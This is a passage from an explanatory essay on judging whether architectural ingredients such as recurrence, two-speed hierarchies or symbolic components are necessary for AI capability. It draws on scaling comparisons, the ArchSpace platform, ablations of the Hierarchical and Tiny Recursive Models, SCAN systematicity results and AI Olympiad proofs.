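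The LSTM may also have been poorly tuned. Researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs. They took most of the LSTM's settings from a 2017 recipe. When they removed the recipe's dropout, a technique that guards against memorising the training data, the loss in a trial fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They kept another part of the recipe, which let the training signal reach back only 32 tokens at a time, although the text came in pieces of 128 tokens. They left out improved LSTMs from later years, and they acknowledge that better settings might shrink the gap or even change the slope.

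We can conclude that transformers are more compute-efficient than plain LSTMs at the scales tested, and probably much more so at larger ones. But the experiment doesn't show that recurrence made the LSTM less efficient, because the two designs differ in several ways. The LSTM had only one recurrent layer and no attention, and either of those could be why it fell behind.

### Recurrence alongside attention

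To find out what recurrence contributes, we need to compare two networks with attention, only one of which also has recurrent layers. Researchers can now build both at large scale using newer recurrent layers, including state-space models such as Mamba and some forms of linear attention. Like an LSTM, these layers carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next. But they update it by a linear rule, which lets chips process many steps in parallel during training and removes much of the hardware disadvantage that LSTMs had.

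Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use a layer called Gated DeltaNet, with this update rule:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

S_t is the state after token t, a grid of numbers that works like a small lookup table. The vector k_t is an address in the table, and v_t is the content to store there. The number α_t makes old content fade, β_t controls how much of the content at that address the layer erases before writing, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The layer is recurrent because it computes each state from the previous one, S_{t−1}.

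Purely recurrent models struggle to copy or recall exact passages from a long text because their fixed-size state can't hold all of it. Attention does this well, but its memory use grows with the length of the text. Developers therefore combine the two in hybrid models. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in these models the recurrent layers help determine what to retrieve and the attention layers retrieve it.

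Merrill and colleagues made one of the cleanest comparisons so far. Olmo 3 7B is an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI with about 7 billion parameters. In three quarters of its layers, each token can attend only to a limited window of recent text. The team replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, kept nearly everything else the same, and trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens.

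The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss with 35% fewer tokens and Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with 49% fewer. Since the two models need about the same compute per token, these are compute-equivalent gains of roughly 1.5 and 2. The gain can therefore depend on how we measure performance, even for the same pair of models.

The hybrid's headline result on long texts comes partly from a new method the team used to prepare it for them. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long documents, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. When the team prepared the hybrid with the method used for Olmo 3, it scored 76.9. This reduces its lead from 14.1 points to 6.0, and even that may partly reflect smaller changes to the later stages of training.

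This is good evidence that recurrent layers can help a model that already has attention, at least when they replace windowed attention. It also means that the shift away from recurrence after 2017 was evidence against designs that relied on it entirely or almost entirely, not against recurrence in general.

### Hybrids on the leaderboards

By late 2026, recurrence was back near the top of the leaderboards. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, and that November's K3.1 Pro version keeps all 69. Kimi Delta Attention is recurrent, despite its name. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that it compresses the history into a fixed-size state and, for each new token, updates that state with the difference between the stored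 value and the new one.

Kimi K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to deeplearning.ai's *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari et al., 2026) describes it as "sweeping leaderboards" and leading the open models. Its design is not unusual. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 2026 models most often give about a quarter of their layers attention that can reach the whole text. The paper predicts that leading models will keep a minority of such layers, and states that a purely recurrent model at the frontier would prove it wrong.

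K3's scores show that a mostly recurrent network can compete with the best models, but they can't show that recurrence made it better. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but credits this to changes in architecture, training methods and data together, so the figure can't isolate recurrence's contribution.

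Developers may also choose recurrent layers because they are cheaper to run, whatever their effect on capability. Raschka describes most of K3's changes, including Kimi Delta Attention, as ways to reduce the cost of running the model. According to Merrill and colleagues, a standard attention layer in a model the size of theirs would need 512 mebibytes of memory for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while a recurrent layer needs about one. A company might accept slightly worse answers to save that much memory, but we can't determine from the leaderboard whether it had to.

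OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models contain recurrent layers. We can therefore learn very little about recurrence inside the network from the top leaderboard scores.

### Models that read their own output

Even a pure transformer has another kind of recurrence when it generates text. The network produces one token, the software adds it to the text, and the network processes the longer text to produce the next token. Each token can therefore influence every later step. The text acts as a state that the system feeds back into itself, so the system as a whole is recurrent although the network is not.

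Suppose a model reads about a light switch and a long series of flips, some of which happen only if the light is already on, and must say whether the light ends up on. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps before each token, and mathematicians have proved limits on what such a network can compute in one pass. But if it writes down the state of the switch after each flip, it can continue from that state in the next pass.

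The two kinds of recurrence can partly replace each other. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that hybrid models can solve certain tasks with less written working than pure transformers, because their recurrent layers track the state as the text comes in. In Mackie's terms, a recurrent layer and a written record can belong to different packages that produce the same result.

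The written text differs from an LSTM's state, though, because the state has a fixed size and gets overwritten, while the text keeps growing and the model can look back at any part of it. The text also takes in less information at each step, since the model adds only one token while a recurrent layer can update thousands of numbers.

This matters for the argument from success, because a chatbot's achievements show only that a system can do a great deal without recurrent layers. The chatbot still had recurrence, because it could loop through its own text. That loop clearly helped on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once the harness stopped deleting its reasoning. In Tran and colleagues' verb test, by contrast, the transformer had to answer without writing anything down first, so any recurrence would have had to be inside the network.

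Someone who believes that general intelligence needs recurrence in the broad sense can therefore accept everything that transformers have achieved. But this broad claim is much less interesting than the narrow one. It means roughly that an intelligent system must be able to use the results of its own earlier steps, which few people would deny, and it gives an engineer no reason to prefer an LSTM.

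### ArchSpace and what a fair comparison takes

Comparing two finished models is the easiest way to study an ingredient, but it rarely shows what that ingredient does. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models: Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid with recurrent layers, and Qwen3-8B, which uses only attention. On a test of tracking variables through a 28,000-token text, the hybrid scored 30 out of 30 and the all-attention model scored 10. But the all-attention model processed long prompts 2.65 to 5.16 times as fast. Neither result isolates the effect of the recurrent layers, because the models also differ in size, training and tokenizer, and the tracking tests ran on different versions of the software.

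Verma sorts such comparisons into four levels.

- Boundary: the models and the software both differ.
- Controlled operational: the software, hardware and workload are the same, but the models differ in many ways.
- Matched comparative: the models also share a family, scale, training and tokenizer.
- Causal ablation: only the component in question differs.

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public platform of the same name in November 2026, with a procedure for getting close to the top level. A researcher first posts the proposed change, the baseline it will be compared with and a plan for testing it. Researchers then train the new design and the baseline on the same data with the same tokenizer, and measure their loss on the same held-out text.

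In the first phase, researchers train models at five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs and fit a scaling curve to each design. This directly addresses the crossing problem. The researchers can choose how thoroughly to search for good settings.

| Setting | What researchers search for the new design | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: they reuse the baseline's best settings | 5 |
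| 2 | The best split of each budget between model size and amount of text | 20–30 |
| 3 | The same, plus the learning rate and the number of tokens per training step | 320–480, with the suggested grid |

The setting that takes the least compute favours the baseline, because the new design has to run with hyperparameters tuned for the baseline. A win there is impressive, but a loss may only mean that the hyperparameters didn't suit the new design. For a design as different from the baseline as an LSTM is from a transformer, only the third setting would be a fair test.

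Wang and colleagues also tested their curves by predicting the loss of four larger runs, which used up to about ten times the largest budget used to fit the curves. Every prediction was within 0.5% of the result. Extrapolating that far is much safer than extrapolating across the 100,000-fold gap between the small LSTM experiments and 2023.

In the second phase, researchers train a billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens, then on 10 billion tokens of long texts, and test it on benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that the settings with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark scores, so a design that does better on a scaling curve may not do better on benchmarks. They also compare models only at the end of each training stage, because the ranking can reverse when the learning rate falls late in training. Contributors have to record failed as well as successful trials,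 so reviewers can see how much effort went into each side of a comparison.

ArchSpace's own baselines show why these controls are necessary. One follows the hybrid design of Qwen3.5, and the other follows Olmo 3, which has no recurrent layers. After both phases of training, the hybrid scored 57.0 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, and the Olmo 3 model scored 36.1. Recurrence may not explain this gap, because Wang and colleagues had tuned the second-phase settings for the hybrid and reused them for the other model. The Olmo 3 model also used about 16% less compute and ran on different software during the tests. For these reasons, Wang and colleagues decline to rank the two models.

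A fair comparison would require tuning the Olmo 3 model as carefully as the hybrid. The search for the hybrid's settings took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, roughly eleven times the compute of training it once with the settings it found.

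## Removing one component at a time, with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model as the case

Even with careful tuning, ArchSpace's two baselines would differ in more than recurrence. Isolating one component requires an ablation, which changes only that component.

### How to run an ablation

The calculation is a subtraction:

effect of X = score with X − score without X

It is hard to define "without X." Removing a component usually changes both the number of weights and the amount of compute, and adding layers to restore one often changes the other. The researcher also has to replace the component with something, such as a simpler component or a block of zeros. If the network wasn't trained with zeros there, part of the drop in score may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the component.

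The researcher must also decide whether to train the network again, which changes what a drop in score can show.

| After removing X, the researcher | A lower score shows that |
|---|---|
| tests the same trained network | this network had come to rely on X |
| retrains it with the old settings | this way of training works worse without X |
| retrains it and searches for new settings | the best version anyone found without X is worse |

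To show that an ingredient is necessary, researchers need to at least retrain the model without it, because the model can often learn another way to do the same job.

### A model with two speeds

Sapient Intelligence, a research lab in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a network of only 27 million parameters, modelled on the way different regions of the brain work at different speeds. (This is not the Wang of ArchSpace.) HRM keeps a fast state, z_L, and a slow state, z_H, and updates them in turn:

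z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the puzzle, and f_L and f_H are small transformers of four layers each. HRM makes two fast updates and then a slow one, and repeats this cycle once. A final layer turns the slow state into an answer. The slow module is meant to plan while the fast module works out details.

An outer loop lets HRM start again from the states it ended with, up to 16 times, and produce a better answer. During training, a method called deep supervision corrects the network after every pass.

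HRM scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model. Wang and colleagues credited HRM's performance to its brain-like hierarchy. As further evidence, they reported that while HRM solved Sudokus, its slow state effectively used about 90 dimensions and its fast state about 30. An untrained copy showed no such difference. They compared the pattern to a similar one in the mouse cortex. They conceded that this evidence is correlational and that nobody had tested whether the hierarchy was causally necessary.

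The HRM paper compares HRM with a transformer of the same size that answers in one pass, and reports that HRM more than doubled the transformer's score. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) cites figures from that work of 21.0% for the transformer and 40.3% for HRM, which is slightly less than double. The transformer lacked both HRM's two speeds and its outer loop, so the comparison couldn't show which of them had helped. Jolicoeur-Martineau also points out that the HRM paper has no table of ablations.

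### Replacing the hierarchy

The ARC Prize Foundation ran the missing experiments and reported them in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It first checked HRM's score, which it quotes as 41%. On 100 semi-private tasks, HRM scored 32%. The Foundation considers the nine-point drop to be at the high end of normal, because the public and semi-private sets were not matched for difficulty, and adds that a model overfitted to the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

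The Foundation then replaced the two-speed network with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. Combining the Foundation's account with the figures that Jolicoeur-Martineau gives for the same experiments, we get roughly this:

| | One pass | With the outer loop |
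|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | About the same as HRM | 35.7% |
| HRM's two-speed network | 19% | 39.0% |

Wang and colleagues compared a transformer that made a single pass with a two-speed hierarchical network that ran in a loop, so they credited the hierarchy with a gain that came mostly from the loop. The loop added about 20 points to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score. The hierarchy added 3.3 points inside the loop and nothing in a single pass.

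Even the last few points may not be due to the hierarchy. The Foundation matched the two networks' weights but not their compute. In each pass HRM makes six updates of four layers, or 24 layers in total, while an eight-layer transformer with about as many weights runs only eight. The Foundation also ran both networks in HRM's pipeline. Correcting either imbalance would probably have narrowed the gap. But HRM did worse when the number of fast or slow updates was changed from two, which could mean that the hierarchy helped, or only that the other settings suited two.

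Most of the loop's benefit came from the early passes. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. When the Foundation trained HRM with up to 16 passes but allowed it only one at test time, it still scored more than 15 points higher than a version trained with one. So the loop seems to have helped mainly by training a better network, and less by letting HRM compute for longer on a new puzzle.

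The Foundation also removed part of the training data. HRM had trained on the worked examples from 960 tasks, including the 400 it would be tested on, but not on the test answers. When the Foundation kept only the examples from those 400 tasks, the score fell from 41% to 31%. HRM therefore got most of its score by training on the worked examples of the test tasks, much as the test-time training entries in the ARC competitions do.

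### Further tests of the hierarchy

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, ran a similar ablation on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus with 1,000 training puzzles. They deleted the slow module and doubled the fast one to eight layers, leaving a single state. This flat network matched or slightly beat HRM and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for HRM on the same chip. Because the flat network also trained faster, this result is stronger evidence against the hierarchy than the ARC Prize result. They also found that HRM's learned signal for when to stop looping didn't help at test time, when running every pass worked best.

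Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained four alternatives to HRM on the same puzzles. A single-state transformer that looped 16 times solved 51.4% of 500 test Sudokus, slightly more than HRM. A transformer of the same size that made one pass solved 0.4% at best.

This result does not show that recurrence is necessary, although they present it that way. The one-pass transformer did about a sixteenth as much computation on each puzzle, and it trained on variations of only 1,000 Sudokus. Wang and colleagues report that a one-pass transformer reached 16.9% accuracy when it trained on all 3.8 million available puzzles. The experiment does show that looping is a very efficient way to learn hard Sudokus from little data, whether or not the loops run at two speeds.

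These Sudoku scores are also noisy. The looping transformer that solved 51.4% solved only 32.6% one training epoch later, a much larger change than the differences in dispute. Changes to the training and testing procedure can matter even more. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, raised HRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 54.5% to 96.9% without changing its architecture. They added easier puzzles to the training set, gave the network several equivalent versions of each test puzzle, and pooled answers from several saved copies of the network. The easier puzzles fixed a failure in which HRM could get a Sudoku wrong even when only one cell was blank.

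Some evidence still favours the hierarchy. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compares separate fast and slow modules with one shared module, at equal size. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules update a grid of cells. On ordinary text, *HRM-Text* (2026) reports better results from HRM than from a single-state looping transformer. The puzzle experiments can't rule out that two speeds help with language.

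### Removing parts from a trained network

Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses one network with 7 million parameters for both kinds of update. TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the procedure around a trained TRM without retraining it. Normally, TRM solves 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and the most common answer is chosen. It solved 40.00% of the tasks with this voting and 29.25% without it. The difference of almost 11 points is about twice the most that ARC Prize could attribute to HRM's hierarchy.

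HRM and TRM attach a learned task identifier to each puzzle. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the identifiers with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero.

ARC Prize explains that HRM's network sees only the input grid and the identifier, never the worked examples, so the identifier is its only clue to which rule applies. TRM inherited this arrangement. Removing the identifier from either model therefore cannot show that identifiers are essential for solving ARC tasks. Testing that would require retraining the network with the examples as input. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had tried this. It worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but identifiers did significantly better on the small official set.

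The figure of 27 million parameters for HRM also leaves out the codes it learns for the puzzle identifiers. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) counts another 449 million parameters in the table of these codes, or 512 for each of about 876,000 versions of the puzzles. The 27 million are therefore about 6% of the system's learned parameters.

In Rodrigues and Kang's experiments on trained copies of HRM, the effect of removing a component depended heavily on what replaced it. On Sudoku, setting the fast state to zero at every pass reduced per-cell accuracy by 19.3 points, while freezing it after the first pass barely reduced accuracy. On mazes, zeroing the fast state in a single pass reduced the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 points, but swapping in the fast state from a different maze reduced it by 43 to 56 points. A researcher who tried only one replacement could have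 concluded that the fast state was vital or that it was useless, depending on which one they tried.

Ablations can also test claims about what a network has learned. Rodrigues and Kang could tell from HRM's internal activity, with about 88% accuracy, whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule. Yet when they erased the activity pattern carrying this information, HRM did no worse than when they erased a random pattern. A network can therefore contain information without depending on it, at least in the form the researchers found.

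### What one recipe needs

In TRM, unlike in HRM, the second state looked essential. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the two states into one, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. According to *Less is More*, the slow state holds the current answer and the fast state holds the working, so a single state has to store both.

A year later, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, built a version with one state that beat TRM. Leaving out a normalisation step, its update is

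s ← (1 − a) s + a f(s + x)

where s is the state, f is the network and a sets how fast the state changes. Each channel of the state has its own a, from 1 for channels that hold only the latest output down to 1/49 for channels that change slowly. The answer comes only from the slower half. Glass and colleagues gave both models the same data, number of weights and compute, and tuned both. The single-state model reached 92.1% on Sudoku-Extreme at its best, and TRM reached 88.3%.

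Without the slow averaging, the single-state model solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. It was memorising. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, describe a further remedy, a connection that feeds the starting state into every update. With it, a single-state model matched TRM on Sudoku, and without it the model did much worse. In Mackie's terms, the second state belongs to one package, and at least two other packages do the same job:

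good Sudoku results from little data ↔ (loop ∧ second state) ∨ (loop ∧ slow averaging) ∨ (loop ∧ link to the starting state)

Removing one component at a time tests only the ingredients in designs that people have tried. Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablation was sound, but it showed what the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) needed, not what every small looping network needs.

Glass and colleagues' result could also be read as support for the hierarchy. Their model has one state and one update rule, but it still has fast and slow parts, and giving every channel the same speed lowered its score by about 9 points. These experiments are strong evidence that a hierarchy is unnecessary if the word means two separate modules, but they support the idea fairly well if it means only that some of the network's memory changes more slowly than the rest.

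### Redundant parts and overlapping gains

If two parts of a system can do the same job, removing either one hardly changes the score because the other takes over. A researcher could report that neither part matters, although removing both would ruin the system. Something similar happened inside HRM. Zeroing the fast state in any single pass of a Sudoku lowered the score by less than a point, presumably because the network rebuilt it from the slow state and the puzzle, but zeroing it in every pass lowered the score by 19.3 points.

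The remedy is to remove parts in combination, but the number of experiments grows quickly. A system with 10 optional parts needs 10 experiments to remove each part once, 45 to remove every pair, and 1,024 to try every combination. When each experiment is a full training run, almost nobody can run all 1,024.

Gains from separate improvements can also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9x, where multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7x. If we shrink all the gains in proportion on a logarithmic scale so that their product matches the measured 7.9x, a change that saves 2x on its own contributes only about 1.6x. Components can also help each other, as HRM's hierarchy and outer loop may have done, since the hierarchy gave no gain in a single pass.

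Jolicoeur-Martineau's results on Sudoku-Extreme show how badly the sums can go wrong. Each row undoes one of the changes that separate TRM from HRM.

| Change to TRM | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Send the training signal back through only the last two updates | 56.5% | 30.9 |
| Make fewer updates in each pass | 73.7% | 13.7 |
| Use attention instead of a simpler layer | 74.7% | 12.7 |
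| Use four layers instead of two, with fewer updates | 79.5% | 7.9 |
| Stop averaging the weights over the course of training | 79.9% | 7.5 |
| Use separate networks for the two speeds | 82.4% | 5.0 |
| Restore HRM's method of learning when to stop | 86.1% | 1.3 |

The losses add up to 79.0 points. If they were independent, undoing all seven changes would leave an accuracy of 8.4%. HRM, which is roughly TRM with all seven undone, scores 55.0%, only 32.4 points below TRM. Dividing each loss by that gap, one could truthfully say that the training signal accounts for 95% of TRM's advantage, the extra updates for 42%, and the simpler layer for 39%, but the seven shares add up to 244%.

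## Finding where the ingredient sits, with symbolic components as the case

An ablation can only remove a component that the researcher has located. HRM and TRM were small enough for researchers to list their parts. A chatbot that can run programs is a huge network surrounded by conventional software, and much of what the network has learned is hard to locate. Even if the network has no symbolic component, the system may have one in its conventional software.

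Symbols are a good case for this check because people have placed them in all four places where a system can have an ingredient: its architecture, training data, tools and learned mechanisms.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, made the classic claim that intelligence needs symbols. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed that being a physical symbol system, as they called it, is both necessary and sufficient for "general intelligent action".

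They define a physical symbol system as a machine that stores structures made of symbols and can create, change, copy and destroy them. The machine must also be able to use a structure to affect the thing it stands for, or to behave in a way that depends on that thing. Finally, it must be able to carry out a process that a structure describes, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

By "sufficient", Newell and Simon meant only that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence, so an ordinary computer with nothing useful on it isn't intelligent. By "necessary", they meant that any system with general intelligence "will prove upon analysis" to be a physical symbol system.

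The phrase "upon analysis" means that the hypothesis doesn't require a designer to put the symbols in. A neural network that learned to store and manipulate symbols would support it, even if the network's architecture contained nothing symbolic. The hypothesis would be empty if running on a computer were enough to qualify, because computers are physical symbol systems and every AI system would then qualify automatically. Newell and Simon ruled out this reading by saying that they were making a specific claim about how an intelligent machine is organised, beyond the fact that a computer can run any program.

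They treated the hypothesis as empirical and gave separate evidence for each half. For sufficiency, they pointed to twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, played games and parsed language. For necessity, they relied on psychology, where models that manipulate symbols had done well at explaining how people solve problems. They also cited the lack of any rival theory specific enough to test.

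The evidence for necessity was much weaker. It came from a single species, and the lack of a rival in 1976 showed only that nobody had built one yet. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which has many exceptions but still helps researchers decide what to look for. That is a reasonable way to defend a research programme, but a single exception would refute the claim that symbols are necessary.

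Whether a network fits the definition also depends on its harness. Newell and Simon required the system to hold an essentially unlimited number of structures, each of which lasts until something changes it. A language model on its own can work with only a limited amount of text. If a harness lets it save and edit files and run programs, the whole system fits the definition fairly well. GPT-6 Astra had such a harness when it kept notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

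### Systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar idea against neural networks, then often called connectionist models. They started from the fact that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast the way people learn a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone could memorise the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers are never like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that this is because speakers build both sentences from the same parts, and that thoughts must be made of parts in the same way because thinking is systematic too. Connectionist models, as they describe them, don't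 operate on structured expressions, so Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network.

But they accept that engineers can build a symbolic machine out of network units. The brain could be a network in its wiring and a symbol system at the level of thought. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If their networks can't explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, and if they explain it by implementing a symbol system, they haven't offered an alternative to one.

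A test score can't resolve this dilemma. If a network fails a test of systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism stands, and if it passes, it may have implemented symbols, which we could only find out by looking inside it. The dilemma matters much less to engineers than to psychologists. An engineer who wants a systematic machine doesn't mind if training has produced a symbol system, because nobody had to build it.

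### SCAN and the "missing" component

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into a benchmark called SCAN. It consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. They trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested the networks on the rest.

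Accuracy depended heavily on which commands the networks trained on. When a random fifth of the commands was held back, the best network got 99.8% of them right. One network got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. When the networks trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and were tested on longer ones, the best score was 20.8%.

In the test closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, the networks saw "jump" only as a single word during training. They saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, so they had plenty of evidence about what "twice" and "around left" mean. The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right.

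Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not work out general rules from their examples, and called this ability "the fundamental component that current models are missing". This can easily be read as a claim that the networks lacked a part, and *Generalization without Systematicity* itself suggests adding structure, such as a separate memory for variables, as one possible remedy. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that a recurrent network with separate routes for syntax and meaning did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. This shows that added structure can help, but not that it is necessary.

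The original experiments give two reasons to be careful about blaming the network's design. First, the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%. The network had seen the action LTURN in many other commands, such as "walk left", but had seen JUMP only with the single word "jump". Second, adding combined "jump" commands to the training data raised the score to 38.3% with 8 of them and 88.4% with 32. The design was the same in both cases. The networks could combine "jump" with other words after seeing some examples, though they needed far more than a person would.

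Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of their networks, but all were recurrent networks with one or two layers, trained in the same way on the same examples. If the training was at fault, we learn little more from the 180 designs than we would from one.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to SCAN, argues that the benchmark doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. That would weaken arguments from both success and failure on SCAN.

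### The same network, trained differently

*Generalization without Systematicity* suggested another remedy, which was to train a network on many small learning problems that share the same kind of rules. Lake and Baroni (2023) tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, using a standard transformer with no added symbolic machinery. In each practice problem, the network had to work out the answer to a new command from a few examples. For SCAN, they shuffled the meanings of words between problems, so the network couldn't memorise what "jump" meant and had to learn how to pick up a word's meaning from an example and use it in combinations.

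They compared this with ordinary training of the same architecture. The scores below are the share of commands each network got exactly right.

| SCAN test | Ordinary training | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 100.00% | 99.98% |
| "Jump" in new combinations | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| "Around right" in new combinations | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| "Opposite right" in new combinations | 0.00% | 99.94% |

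Models got "jump" right without a built-in symbolic component, so it was wrong to conclude from the 2017 failures on this test that the architecture was missing a part.

Symbols may still have played a role. The benchmark's designers wrote the algebraic rules that generated the examples. In the related experiments with invented words, a program generated a new set of rules for each of 100,000 practice problems, so a symbolic system produced the data even though the network wasn't one. The network may also have learned to handle symbols internally, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect of any network that passed.

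The new training also didn't help on the SCAN test that requires longer sequences of actions than the network has practised, where the network got every command wrong. Lake and Baroni accept that their method works when a new problem resembles the practice problems and fails when it doesn't. A defender of built-in rules could fairly say that a system that really understood "twice" and "and" would not be affected by the length of the sequence.

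People aren't perfectly systematic either. In the experiment with invented words, 25 people learned from 14 examples that "dax" meant a red circle, "dax fep" meant three of them, and so on. Their answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time, and the network's did 82.4% of the time. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-style mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. But the human score matters for the linking premise, because plenty of generally intelligent people will fail a test of systematicity that demands perfect answers.

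### Two Olympiads

The best example supporting the need for symbolic components came from competition mathematics, but results a year later undercut most of that support. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six hard problems worth 42 points in total. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of them and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

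Both systems had obvious symbolic components. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A neural network suggested steps, and Lean rejected invalid ones. AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model to suggest extra points and lines for a diagram and a rule-based engine to work out what followed from them. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Within days, Marcus (2024) used the two systems in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* to argue for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic components, known as neurosymbolic AI.

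In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, the model reasoned for hours without external aids. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, also working in ordinary language.

Symbolic systems did just as well that summer. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* reports that some entrants answered in Lean, and that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the problems. At least two packages, in Mackie's sense, therefore produced five correct solutions. Only one of them included a proof checker, so a checker isn't necessary at run time for Olympiad problems of this difficulty.

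A symbolic component might still have been necessary in training. OpenAI hasn't published a full account of how it trained the model, so outsiders can't rule out that the model learned from proofs a checker had approved. The same ambiguity applies to the chess networks of 2024, which played without search but learned from Stockfish's search.

### Finding a proof and checking it

By 2026, models had moved on from competition problems to open ones. At the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems by an internal version of Astra. Mathematicians had made no progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that each solution cost less than $2,000 in tokens, though OpenAI didn't say how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve. The published files include formal versions in Lean.

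One result concerns joining every pair of points with a line in one of k colours. With enough points, some three of them must form a triangle of a single colour. For two colours, six points are enough. The model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours, which settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Someone could easily take the Lean files as evidence that the model needed a symbolic component to do this. Whether it did depends on when Lean came in. There are three possibilities:

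- During training, when a checker can reward the model for valid proofs.
- During the search, when a checker can reject a bad step and the model can try another, as AlphaProof did.
- After the search, when a checker confirms a proof that the model has already found.

Only the first two could have helped the model find the proof. In the third, Lean gives mathematicians a reason to believe the proof, which is very useful but has nothing to do with how the model reasoned. A published Lean file shows that the proof passed the checker, but not which of the three happened.

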